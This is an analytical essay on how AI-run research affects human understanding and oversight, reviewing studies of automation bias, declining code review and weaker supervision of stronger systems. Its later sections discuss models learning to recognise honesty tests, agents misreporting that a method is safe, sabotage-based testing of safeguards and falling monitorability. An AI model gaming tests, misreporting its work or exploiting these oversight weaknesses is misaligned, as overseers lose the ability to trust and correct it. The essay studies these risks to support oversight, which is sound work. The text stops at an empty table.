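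Memorising the program's moves can't fully explain the players' improvement, because they also played better in positions that nobody could have memorised. About 40% of all the human moves matched the program's first choice, but Shin and colleagues found that the rest had improved too. So had moves made after the 20th, by which point almost every game has reached a position that nobody has seen before, and moves made just after an opponent had departed from the program's preferred line. Some copying certainly happened. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes a steep rise since 2017 in how often people and programs choose the same move, and suggests that people copy the machine's solutions and keep them in circulation.

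In a natural experiment described in the review *Computers and chess masters*, Go players in the South Korean army who had no access to the new programs didn't improve significantly, while their peers outside did. This makes it much more likely that the programs caused the improvement. But Beheim's *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (2025) studied over 118,000 games from the past four centuries and found that AI had disrupted opening moves only modestly and briefly, so the programs didn't overturn the whole human tradition.

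These games show that experts can learn from a superhuman machine when they have a strong reason to. Go professionals can't consult a program during a match, so they have to learn its ideas to benefit from them. Most scientists will not have such a strong reason unless somebody gives them one, because they can consult a program while they work.

### Simpler proofs of a surprising result

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis tests whether researchers can understand results that AI finds. Fortnow reports that within days of the companies' refutations in October, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted their own proofs, which aimed for simplicity instead of the fastest possible algorithm. Fortnow recommends O'Donnell's to anyone who wants to understand the result. OpenAI also arranged for three complexity theorists to verify and study its proof, including Russell Impagliazzo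 and Mohan Paturi, who introduced the hypothesis in 1999. According to Cook (2026), *An elementary refutation of ETH*, there was an even simpler refutation by 28 November.

O'Donnell and Kintali put their names to the proofs, but that doesn't show how much of the simplifying they did and how much AI did. The episode is better evidence of demand for explanations. Experts who already knew the hypothesis was false wanted to see why, and soon had a version they could follow.

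It also counts against the writer Bhattacharya's prediction in *The Spectator* that once a machine has a proof, people will have little incentive to look for a more illuminating one. He reasons that prestige goes to whoever is first, and that grants and students then move on. But the hypothesis was one of the most important assumptions in the field, and many of the hundreds of other results from October may never attract someone like O'Donnell.

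A result that looks foreign at first may become familiar. Avigad's *What is mathematics now, and what should it be?* quotes a 1964 letter by the number theorist Carl Ludwig Siegel about a textbook by Serge Lang. Siegel was disgusted that the new abstract style had left his own contributions "disfigured and made unintelligible," and he feared that mathematics would perish before the century ended. Later mathematicians grew up with that style and found it natural. But they had Lang and many others to teach them, and there might be nobody who could teach a large machine-made proof.

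### AI as the better teacher

Explaining is easier to hand over to AI than understanding. AI helped draft Rubinstein's guide to the Riemann proof. Etingof and Gerovitch, who write that mathematicians will be needed as communicators, disclose that they used ChatGPT to improve the exposition of their ideas.

Human explanations don't set a very high standard for AI to meet. Thurston complained that most of the audience at an average mathematics talk gets little from it. They may be lost within the first five minutes and sit through the other fifty-five. He thought that people convey understanding most easily in conversation, because the speaker can find out where the listener is stuck. An AI system can hold that kind of conversation with a thousand people at once and answer the same question as often as each of them needs.

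People have some advantages as teachers. A mathematician who struggled with an idea last month remembers what was confusing about it, and shares the listener's sense of space and motion, which Thurston thought important to mathematical thinking. But these advantages are a matter of degree, and AI may overcome them. If it does, people will still be the ones who understand, but the job of interpreter, on which Etingof and Gerovitch rely, may pass to AI, like the job of prover.

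This might not be a great loss. The Oxford mathematician András Juhász argues in *AI and Mathematics* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that the aim should be to increase public knowledge and understanding, whether people or machines make the discoveries. On that view, a world with excellent machine teachers and many curious students would be better than one where a few professionals understood a great deal but explained it badly.

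### Who would pay for understanding

Until recently, funders who wanted a theorem or a drug had to hire people who understood the subject. The understanding came with the result, so funders didn't have to decide what it was worth on its own. If AI can supply results without that understanding, funders will need to budget for it separately.

There is some sign that funders value understanding. In *Knowledge Collapse*, an essay for Boston Review, Harris reports that the word "understand" appears in the abstracts of nine out of ten proposals that his mathematics department sent to the US National Science Foundation this year. This shows that applicants think the foundation wants to hear about understanding, but not whether it would still fund mathematicians if AI could supply the theorems.

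Etingof and Gerovitch offer several reasons for optimism. Societies have long paid for pure mathematics for the sake of knowledge, universities change slowly, and donors have endowed many positions with money that universities generally can't spend on anything else. They compare mathematicians to a fire department, which a town keeps because it can't create one in an emergency. Endowments and the slow pace of change at universities will probably protect some people who already have jobs, but they are less help to a 24-year-old looking for one.

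Windows on Theory's *Math after AI* (2026) is more realistic because it treats research funding as something that has changed before and can change again. It predicts that education will remain one of mathematicians' main occupations. That seems plausible, but a professor who mostly teaches settled material to undergraduates won't necessarily understand AI's latest proofs. Understanding frontier results takes months of work, and the case for funding that work is weakest in subjects where an unexplained result is just as useful as an explained one.

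### Feeling that one understands

If people mostly learn science from AI, they also need to know when they have learned it. The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett argued in Nature in 2024 that AI could lead to a phase of science in which "we produce more but understand less". They warn that scientists who rely on AI may think they understand a subject more deeply than they do. These scientists may also think they are exploring every plausible hypothesis when they are exploring only those that suit AI, or that a tool is objective when it reflects the views of the people who built it.

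Their article makes an argument and doesn't test it on scientists, but earlier psychology research gives good support for the first illusion. In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, and then to explain in detail how the devices worked. People rated their understanding lower after trying to explain. A fluent explanation from an AI system could easily cause the same overconfidence, because following each step feels much like being able to work it out oneself.

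Something similar may have happened to one of the chess grandmasters. This player solved a puzzle correctly, looked at AlphaZero's longer plan, and said it seemed convincing, but then rejected AlphaZero's move on a later puzzle based on the same concept. One wrong answer proves little, and the later puzzle may have been harder. But without that puzzle, nobody would have had reason to doubt that the player had learned the concept.

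De Regt's account suggests how to check whether someone understands a result. After reading an AI's explanation of a theorem, a mathematician can put it away and try to say what goes wrong if one of the conditions is dropped, or try to use the method on a related problem. Anyone who can't do either has learned only that the theorem is true. These checks take little effort, but people have to want to know whether they understand.

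### The worth of discovery to the discoverer

Many scientists would also miss making the discoveries. Avigad writes that the people he talks to worry less about their jobs than about what it will feel like to do mathematics. Most of them chose the subject because they enjoy thinking, and it is hard to find the motivation to struggle with a question that ChatGPT can answer in seconds. Harris recalls that the mathematician Pierre Deligne chose his career when he learned that "one could earn one's living by playing". In *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI*, a draft plan for Dutch mathematics, Brune and van Erven (2026) insist that the joy of discovery is "not a bonus" but part of what makes the discipline worth teaching.

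The philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm call the wider problem an "achievement gap". Their 2021 article on automation and work argues that when a machine produces something good, there may be nobody who deserves much credit, a counterpart to the familiar worry that there may be nobody to blame when a machine causes harm. On their view, a person achieves something only by contributing to a valuable result in a way that takes effort and skill. Someone who gets a proof by typing a single prompt has therefore not achieved much.

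Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) describes an extreme case, a world in which technology can do everything better than people can, so nobody needs to work to achieve any practical result. Bostrom thinks people could still adopt goals for the sake of pursuing them, as they do in games, where the rules forbid the easy way to reach the goal.

The usual consolation is that people still play chess, even though computers have beaten the best players since the 1990s. Windows on Theory describes the game as thriving. People also still solve crosswords, although newspapers print the answers. Mathematicians could similarly agree to work on a problem without using AI or looking up an existing proof, and much of the pleasure would remain. Students already do this when they do textbook exercises.

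But chess is a game, and people outside it never needed a particular player to win, so stronger machines didn't make human victories less valuable. Many scientists care about their work because other people need the results, so an exercise wouldn't satisfy them. Windows on Theory also doubts that mathematics without AI could survive as an academic field, even if people keep doing it as a pastime or a sport.

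In applied science, insisting that humans make the discoveries could do harm. Suppose a biologist could spend ten enjoyable years finding a treatment that an AI system would find in a week. The discovery might be the best thing in her life, but patients would be right to ask her to use the AI system instead. She could still spend the ten years working out why the treatment cures them.

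## The argument that losing research roles weakens oversight of AI

People may also need to keep doing research in order to oversee AI. A company that lets AI systems run its experiments still has to know whether the work is sound, and staff who have stopped doing research may not be able to tell. This argument has four premises:

1. Overseeing AI-run research takes people who can tell sound work from unsound without relying on the AI.
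2. People who only monitor an automated system check it badly.
3. People build and keep the skill that oversight needs by doing research.
4. Competition stops companies and other institutions from correcting the loss.

If all four are true, the capacity to oversee AI will fall as AI takes over research, while the need for oversight rises.

Without premise 1, researchers could leave the judging to AI, so losing their skill wouldn't matter for oversight. Premises 2 and 3 describe separate ways for oversight to fail, because the people doing it need both skill and attention. Premise 4 explains why nobody would fix the problem. Without it, a company that saw its staff losing their skills could pay them to practise. This section tests premise 1, and the next three test premises 2, 3 and 4 in turn.

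AI research is the best test case because its product is the system people have to oversee. A mistake in AI research can end up inside a model that carries out the next round of research and reviews the work of other models. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield point out in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) that a company may never detect such a flaw, or may have to retrain the model to remove it.

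### The oversight gap

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, define the terms that the argument needs. People have *oversight* of AI research to the extent that they understand the process and exercise informed control over it to get the outputs they want, for example by reviewing code for errors. *Oversight capacity* is their ability to do this, and includes their expertise, their working hours and their monitoring tools. *Oversight demand* is how much oversight the process needs. The *oversight gap* is then

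$$\text{oversight gap} = \text{oversight needed} - \text{oversight achieved}$$

The formula omits capacity because people don't always use the capacity they have. A laboratory with ten excellent reviewers may still skip a review to meet a deadline.

Suppose a laboratory runs 100 experiments a week that all need review. Its researchers have time to review all 100 but review only 80, leaving 20 unreviewed. AI agents then raise output to 800 experiments a week. The researchers no longer write code, so they have twice as much time for review, and new tools let them review twice as fast. They can now review 400 experiments a week, and they do. Their capacity has quadrupled, but the number of unreviewed experiments has grown from 20 to 400. The argument's conclusion that capacity will fall is therefore stronger than it needs to be, because oversight can become less adequate even while capacity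 rises, if demand rises faster.

Chan and colleagues list ways in which automation could move the gap in either direction:

| | Could narrow the gap | Could widen the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' time | AI does routine work and leaves people more time for oversight | Companies employ fewer researchers, and fast progress puts the rest under pressure |
| Understanding | Agents leave detailed logs of their work | Results become harder to follow, and people lose hands-on knowledge of the systems |
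| Monitoring | AI tools may review work better or more cheaply than people, and companies can watch agents constantly | People give agents instructions and then don't supervise them |
| Errors | Capable systems may make fewer mistakes than people | Systems may make more mistakes, or ones that people find harder to notice |
| Volume and stakes | | Agents produce more work to review, and each decision may matter more |

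Some ways to narrow the gap may help less than they seem to. Researchers who save time on coding may spend it making models more capable, which increases the need for oversight. Logs are useful only if people can tell from them what an agent is doing, and the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that leading models are getting harder to monitor.

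A more reliable agent can also make more mistakes overall if it runs more experiments. An agent that makes half as many mistakes per experiment as a person but runs eight times as many experiments makes four times as many mistakes. Faster progress also raises the stakes of deciding to build the next model, which may bring a larger jump in ability. According to Globaia's summary, the independent evaluator METR studied Anthropic from the inside between August and October 2026. It judged that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had until late 2025, and that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the speedup. METR would not have been surprised by a speedup of 1.3 or 3 times. It also found that AI mostly helped researchers and could not yet make major contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, so the people who would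 have to oversee the work are still closely involved in it.

A widening gap isn't necessarily dangerous. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes this point about a similar quantity, the difference between what AI systems can do and people's combined capacity to control them. Safeguards may remain adequate while that difference grows, or may already be inadequate even if it isn't growing. Chan and colleagues likewise consider changes in the demand for oversight without settling its absolute level. So even if all four premises are true, they show only that oversight is getting worse relative to what AI research needs, not that it is already too weak.

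### What AI researchers know about their own work

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, a figure for August that Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. Bodkin and colleagues quote the definition of "leads", which is more modest than the word suggests, as Claude completing most of a task from a high-level request while a human "supervises, course-corrects, and approves outputs". AI at least collaborates in more than 90% of the company's research work.

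Bodkin and colleagues observe that a person can do what this definition requires without understanding the work. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) makes the same criticism of many systems that keep a "human in the loop" only to approve or reject an AI's output. The 26% therefore measures how much work people delegate, not whether they understand the results.

In August 2025 Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025), published that December, describes a "paradox of supervision", in which using Claude well requires supervising it, but supervising it requires the coding skills that people may lose by using it too much. One employee worried less about being unable to do the work alone than about being unable to use AI safely for work that mattered.

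Others were unconcerned. One admitted to losing skills but thought they would come back if needed. Another said that worrying about getting rusty assumes coding will go back to how it was, and doubted that it would. That may well be right, but it doesn't answer the worry about supervision, because programmers who no longer write code by hand may still have to recognise when code is dangerous. In one security engineer's example, it took experience to see what was wrong with a solution Claude proposed, which was "really smart in the dangerous way", like the idea of a very talented junior engineer.

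The survey shows that some staff feared losing their skills, but it didn't measure whether they had lost any. The answers weren't anonymous, and people with strong opinions about Claude may have been more likely to respond. The survey is also old for this field. More than half of the respondents said they could fully delegate at most a fifth of their work.

By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase, and the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that the eightfold figure overstates the productivity gain because it measures quantity, not quality. The extra code still needs checking, and the company reports that human review has become a bottleneck. One employee said that on days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

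Bodkin and colleagues quote similar remarks from OpenAI staff. Daniel Selsam, a researcher there, wrote that people are losing "the ability and the will" to take real ownership of model-driven research, and admitted that he barely looks at raw code. Another, who posts as roon, said that staff have little choice but to ask one copy of the company's Astra model to read the output of another. A few remarks can't show how common the problem is, especially since Bodkin and colleagues chose them to support a proposal for more oversight.

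### Fewer comments on more code

Bodkin and colleagues also looked for a measurable sign of declining oversight. They studied 2,135 public GitHub projects from 224 organisations that do prominent AI work. GitHub is a site where programmers share code. When someone proposes a change to a project, other people can review it and comment on particular lines before anyone accepts it.

For each month, they counted human comments per thousand lines of code, including only changes that a project accepted within eight weeks and that someone other than the author had reviewed. They counted at most 20 comments per reviewer on any one change, so that a few long arguments wouldn't distort the result. They identified AI-assisted changes by the traces that coding tools leave, such as a line in the description naming the tool. They separately analysed 42 accounts that had at least 300 changes accepted in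 a single quarter.

In the first quarter of 2024, before any of these traces appeared, reviewers left 3.96 comments per thousand lines. By June 2026 they left 1.44 on AI-assisted changes and 1.82 on the rest. The totals that Bodkin and colleagues publish also make it possible to work out the average size of a change and the number of comments it received:

| Reviewed changes | Lines per change | Comments per 1,000 lines | Comments per change |
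|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | 366 | 3.96 | 1.45 |
| June 2026, no AI detected | 603 | 1.82 | 1.10 |
| June 2026, AI detected | 772 | 1.44 | 1.11 |

Most of the fall comes from the changes getting longer. Reviewers made about a quarter fewer comments on each change, but changes written with AI's help gave them roughly twice as much code to read. People also kept reviewing. The share of changes reviewed by at least one other person stayed close to 80% where there was no sign of AI, and was 71% in June 2026 where there was. For the 42 high-volume accounts, it was only 20%. In Chan and colleagues' terms, the demand for oversight seems to have risen a lot while the amount achieved on each change fell slightly.

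Bodkin and colleagues call the decline only "suggestive of reduced attention", and it may have other causes. Automated reviewers may now catch small slips before a person looks, and some of the extra lines may be in files that a program generated and nobody needs to read. A reviewer can also read carefully and find nothing to say. AI tools often leave no trace, so the "no AI detected" group must include some AI-assisted work. Public projects may differ from the leading companies' private code, and the study didn't measure whether more errors got through.

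The developers of Atria Dawn, a Chinese AI model, collected 769 records of their own tasks from 56 participants. *Atria Dawn* (2026) reports that people made the final choice in 85.5% of decisions about methods and parameters, although AI had proposed more than half of the options. In a group of 22 participants, the median number of actions that agents took for each human prompt rose from 11 to 28.5 over four weeks. The developers worry that each decision now rests on more work than one person can inspect closely, and that people may end up as reviewers who can only say "yes".

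That had not happened yet. When a task ran into serious difficulty, people got it moving again in 76% of cases, usually by supplying missing context, diagnosing the problem or changing the method. Someone who can work out why an experiment failed still understands a good deal about it. But many of the researchers also ran their agents in modes that skip requests for permission because it was convenient, although they could have checked more of what the agents did.

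Researchers' grasp of their own work also affects what outsiders can learn about AI companies. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examines a risk report that Anthropic published in February 2026. By then, Anthropic's models had reached the top of most of its autonomy tests, so the company based its judgement of the risk from automated R&D mainly on a survey of 16 employees. If employees understand less of what their models are doing, such surveys will become less informative.

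### Whether overseers must be able to judge the work

The case for premise 1 is that people need some evidence about an AI system that doesn't come from the system itself. A second model's approval isn't enough, because both models may make the same mistake.

This evidence doesn't always have to come from a person's own judgement. The proof checker Lean, for example, can establish that a proof is valid even if nobody can follow it, although somebody still has to understand the statement being proved. AI research rarely has a check this good. Suppose an agent reports that a new training method makes models more honest, raising their pass rate on honesty tests from 80% to 95%. A program can confirm the percentages. But the models may only have learned to recognise the tests, and noticing this possibility takes someone who knows how such tests can mislead.

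Critics of the premise can reply that judging takes less skill than doing. A driver who couldn't build a brake can easily tell whether the car stops. Anthropic's staff already rely on this when they choose what to delegate. One recommended Claude for anything where "validation effort isn't large in comparison to creation effort". The reply is good when a result is easy to test, as with code that either runs or crashes, but weaker when a flaw will show only later or in unusual conditions, as with brakes that work in an ordinary stop but fail on a long descent.

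Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026) accept part of the reply in their position paper *Human-Centric AI Requires a Minimum Viable Level of Human Understanding*. They argue that meaningful oversight requires less understanding than doing the work would. A software developer needn't memorise the exact form of every command, but should understand what must always remain true while the program runs and how it might fail. A doctor may use AI to make diagnoses, but should still be able to list possible explanations for the symptoms and notice when the evidence contradicts the AI.

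They call this minimum the Cognitive Integrity Threshold, and say that anyone above it has three capacities. In the example of the honesty tests, a researcher would use them as follows:

- Verification is the ability to test an output beyond whether it looks plausible. The researcher might check whether the test questions had leaked into the training data.
- Reconstruction is the ability to work out the reasoning behind a result without the AI's help. If a later model started lying, the researcher could trace which change to the training might have caused it.
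- Boundary awareness is the ability to recognise when the work should stop. The researcher might see that results from a small model are not enough to justify using the method on a large one.

Strength in one of these can't make up for the lack of another. Below the threshold, oversight is "empty", meaning that people can still give approval but can't govern what they approve. They would fail the reasons test for meaningful agency, and if they couldn't recognise a bad result, they would usually fail the difference test too.

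The threshold is most useful as a requirement that institutions specify what an overseer must be able to do, then test that ability without AI's help. Bodkin and colleagues propose doing this through comprehension audits, in which researchers explain their work to independent examiners.

It is less clear that oversight has a sharp threshold. Lin and colleagues argue that it often collapses suddenly once understanding falls too low, but they offer no measurements of where this happens. A reviewer who catches 60% of serious errors is better than one who catches 40%, and there is no obvious point between them at which oversight becomes meaningless. A gradual decline could still look sudden from outside, because a reviewer who understands nothing will approve the same things as an expert as long as the AI's work is good. The difference will appear only when something goes badly wrong.

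### Tools that check for people

Better tools may allow fewer people, or less skilled ones, to oversee more AI. Chan and colleagues compare this to the history of programming. Early programmers wrote instructions that corresponded closely to what the machine did. Modern languages hide most of that detail, and developers can use them to write much more complex software that still behaves roughly as they intend. Some experts similarly regard AI that helps with research as just another software tool, according to *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

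The comparison with compilers, the programs that translate code for the machine, is fair in one respect. Most programmers have lost a deep understanding of how a computer manages its memory, as an engineer in Anthropic's survey pointed out, and software development has survived. But a programming language has exact rules, and apart from rare bugs, a compiler applies them the same way every time. When a person asks an agent in English to "make training more stable", the agent has to decide what that means and what it may sacrifice to achieve it. Programmers who don't understand memory can rely on a compiler because experts have tested it thoroughly and millions of people use it, but nobody has comparable grounds for relying on an agent's solution to a new problem.

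AI reviewers can add capacity even without exact rules. When Anthropic examined the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website, it found that an automated review by Claude would have caught about a third of them before they caused trouble. Excellent engineers had missed these bugs, so the gain is real. But the review would have missed the other two-thirds, and because the study looked back at known incidents, it can't show how well Claude finds flaws that nobody has discovered.

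Using several safeguards may help less than their number suggests. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) warns that if AI systems gain capabilities faster than people develop tools to interpret them, safeguards that seem independent may all weaken at once.

People can test how well a reviewing tool works without repeating all its checks. Chan and colleagues propose telling an AI system to sabotage research, for instance by spoiling an experiment, to see whether a company's safeguards detect it. A few experts could test a reviewing tool that thousands of people rely on, much as experts test compilers. This is the best reason to think that oversight could require far fewer skilled people than research employs today. Oversight would still need some skilled people to think of realistic sabotage and recognise failures that the tool missed.

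### Weaker supervisors and stronger systems

People often direct others who know more than they do. A company's board, for example, can decide whether to dismiss a chief executive who understands the business far better than any of its members, because it doesn't have to rely only on what the chief executive says. It hires auditors who can read the accounts, and it can ask people elsewhere in the industry. Under premise 1, overseeing AI also requires independent experts like these, so the example doesn't show that people could oversee AI without being able to judge its research.

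AI researchers have tested a version of this idea with models in place of people. In the Anthropic project, Claude agents that chose their own experiments found a method that let a weak model draw out almost all of a stronger model's ability.

That method was difficult to transfer to full-scale models, and the researchers could calculate its score of 97% only by comparing the strong model with one that had learned from correct answers. Research beyond anyone's understanding would have no such answers, so people could not tell a method that deserved 97% from one that deserved 20%. Bodkin and colleagues write that such techniques have made progress in limited settings, but that they know of no documented case of a leading company using them in production.

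A supervisor who can't follow the research can still limit what an AI system does. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) finds that as AI systems become more capable than their overseers, oversight weakens most where people have to follow the system's reasoning, and less where they can intervene from outside. A guard can cut off an agent's internet access, or a manager can refuse to release a model, without understanding the mathematics behind it. Developers are also building controls that should work even if a model tries to get around them.

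These powers are a serious objection to any claim that people without research skills would be helpless. They work best against harmful actions, such as copying files or shutting down a monitor, and are much less useful against wrong conclusions. If an agent wrongly reports that a training method is safe, it breaks no rule and sets off no alarm, and the people who act on the report cause the harm themselves. They can stop at any time, but they will do so only if someone sees a reason to.

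Premise 1 is therefore true in a narrower form than the argument first suggests. Oversight requires some people who can judge the questions that no fixed check can settle and test the tools that everybody else relies on. Not everyone who works with AI has to be able to judge its research, and no one has to do that research as well as the AI. Nobody has worked out how many people with these skills would be enough. Almost everyone who has them today learned them by doing research before AI could do it for them.

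## How attentively people check automated work

Even a skilled reviewer will miss a mistake if they aren't paying attention. Premise 2 is that people who only monitor an automated system check it badly. Most of the evidence comes from aviation and industry, where pilots and plant operators had handed much of their routine work to machines by the 1980s.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes the problem in industrial plants. Engineers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who must also watch the machine and take over if it fails. By then something has usually gone wrong with the plant, so the operator needs more skill than in normal running. But operators no longer get the practice that normal running used to give them, and they know less about the plant's current state. Bainbridge notes that operators who ran a plant by hand might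 come in up to half an hour early to get a feel for it, which nobody can do before an emergency.

Bainbridge thought people were also bad at watching machines. She cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to something where very little happens. An alarm helps, but somebody has to notice when it is broken. Managers sometimes made operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

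Bainbridge's most serious objection applies even to a perfectly attentive operator. A company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, then asks the operator to check those decisions. The operator can judge only whether they look acceptable, and may have no good basis for that judgment. She called this "an impossible task". Researchers are in much the same position when their AI agents choose experiments better than they do.

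### Watching gauges in a flight simulator

Ten years later, *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported the first experimental evidence that automation makes people worse at spotting its failures. Forty people used a simple flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. They tracked a target and managed the aircraft's fuel by hand while the computer monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that the computer missed.

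*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) gives more detail about an experiment with the same tasks and 24 people. Participants watched four gauges, and 16 malfunctions occurred every ten minutes. The computer always caught 14 of the 16 for some participants, always caught nine for others, and alternated between 14 and nine every ten minutes for the rest. Participants had ten seconds to respond to a malfunction the computer missed.

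In the first ten minutes, people whose computer was consistent did about as well as people whose computer varied, but after that they did significantly worse. By the later sessions, people with the varying computer were catching more than 80% of the failures, while those with the consistent one were still catching few. Both groups had done well when they monitored the gauges by hand. When the experimenters switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes, people used to the consistent computer improved but still didn't catch up.

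It made no significant difference whether the consistent computer missed two in 16 malfunctions or seven in 16. People seem to have formed an opinion of the machine early and stopped revising it, even when the machine was plainly mediocre. But each group was small, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

In another condition in the 1993 paper, people only had to watch for malfunctions. They caught the computer's failures very efficiently, whether or not the computer performed consistently. This shows that automation alone needn't make people inattentive, though it doesn't refute Bainbridge's half-hour limit, which was about sources of information where very little happens.

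Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), attributes complacency to how people divide their attention. It arises when other tasks compete with the automated one. Someone with three tasks, one of which seems to be running fine on its own, will mostly watch the other two. This is often sensible, but they will miss some failures. The review reports that both experts and novices become complacent, and that simple practice doesn't prevent it.

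Automation bias is a related problem that affects decisions. People follow an automated system's wrong advice, or miss a problem because the system didn't point it out. Complacency can cause the misses, since people who have stopped looking at a gauge won't see it change. But people can also follow the system's wrong advice after looking at the evidence themselves.

### Following wrong advice

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment that separates these two kinds of error. Eighty students flew a simulated aircraft and had to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do, but the experimenters had set it to leave six events unannounced and to give a wrong instruction for another six.

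Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, or 41%. Students without it missed an average of 0.18 of the same six, or 3%. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the experimenters had told them that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges were always right. Only one student ignored all six wrong instructions.

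Too much faith in the aid can't fully explain this. The aid announced 94% of events, and students guessed afterwards that it had announced only about 81%, yet they still didn't check it against gauges on the same screen.

Something similar happens to trained professionals using what they believe is AI. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale for how suspicious they look. Each mammogram came with a rating that the radiologists thought an AI system had suggested. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. The other 40 mammograms included some for which the researchers had planted a wrong suggestion. AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* gives the share of mammograms that each group rated correctly:

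| Radiologists | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestion was correct, the groups scored about the same. Experience made a difference only when the suggestion was wrong, and even the most experienced radiologists then misread more than half of the mammograms. A hospital that judged its radiologists by their results when the AI was correct would learn almost nothing about who could catch the AI's mistakes. The figures probably exaggerate the harm from wrong advice, because they compare it with correct advice, and radiologists with no advice would presumably have scored somewhere in between.

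Teaching people about AI doesn't seem to be enough to prevent this. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, describes a trial in which a model's wrong advice misled physicians even though they had been trained in AI literacy. It also describes an eye-tracking study in which people reading medical images became much less accurate when the AI missed a cancer. Sánchez cautions that the evidence of harm comes from single studies or weak designs and doesn't establish how large or lasting the effects are. But the finding about training agrees with Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion, from older research, that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias.

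People can also pay too little attention to a machine that is right. In a randomised trial that Sánchez describes, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on difficult diagnostic cases and physicians without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 92%. Physicians with access would have scored much closer to 92% if they had simply deferred to the model, so people don't always defer to automation. The physicians in this trial also didn't reliably know when they should.

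### Supervising an agent that writes code

Radiologists and pilots judge one suggestion at a time, but someone supervising an AI agent has to judge finished work that may have taken hundreds of steps. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 36 programmers, most of them of intermediate ability, could do this. Each used a coding agent on six short Python tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed an automatic check in two, and passed the check but contained a hidden defect in the other two. The programmers knew that the check covered only basic functions.

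They fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects with a usable result, or 39%. They usually didn't suspect the defects they missed. In 34 of those 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the code at four or five out of five.

In 65 of these 71 failures, the programmer did something beyond the required check. But in 23 cases they did only something generic, such as rerunning the example they had been given or asking the agent to check its own code. In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. The supplied example might not have revealed this. A programmer could have exposed the error by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should give a balance of zero, but only if they thought to test refunds. In five other cases, people ran a test that exposed the defect but didn't realise what the result meant.

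People need skill as well as attention to check automated work, because they have to know what could be wrong. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects and beginners 17%, while experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

Visible failures may have briefly made the programmers more careful. When a hidden defect came immediately after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, people fixed 12 of 24. When one correct task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. Only six people were in the second group, so this is weak evidence, but it fits the simulator experiments, in which people paid less attention to a machine that seemed steady.

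The experiment has no comparison with code written by a person. Programmers might have missed just as many defects in a colleague's work, so automation may not be the cause. People fixed the hardest hidden defect 8% of the time and the easiest 75% of the time, so the overall figure of 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, make a stronger claim, that "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that an agent's constant requests for permission cause "approval fatigue", so people stop reading what they approve, and that people lose track of what the agent is doing because it produces far more than they can follow. They also argue that people gradually lose the skills they would need to step in (see premise 3).

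Mitchell and colleagues add that careless approval could also make the AI worse. Developers often train models on people's approval. If tired supervisors approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim, training will reward confident summaries and simplified plans, which are harder to check. Supervisors will then approve even more without reading. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility and have not measured it. It would also require developers to train on careless approvals, which they could avoid by independently testing some of the approved work.

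They consider the objection that people will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise while keeping track of a long plan. They also think agents are changing too quickly for people to adjust.

Dissanayake and colleagues' results are some evidence against the slogan. After three tasks, the researchers showed the programmers how their code had actually performed. In the next three, the programmers fixed 51% of the hidden defects, up from 28%. They made extra checks about as often as before, but chose better ones and understood the results better. Some of the improvement may have come from practice with the tasks, and a single session is weak evidence about months of supervision. Still, the programmers got better at overseeing an agent by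 doing it, probably because the researchers told them what they had missed, which most people who approve an agent's work never find out.

### Better results with less human reading

The best evidence from medicine shows that people and AI can do better together even when people check less. In Sweden, the MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read in the usual way, by two radiologists, or with AI's help. The software scored each woman's images for risk. Most then went to a single radiologist, while those with the highest scores still went to two. Sánchez gives the results:

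| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
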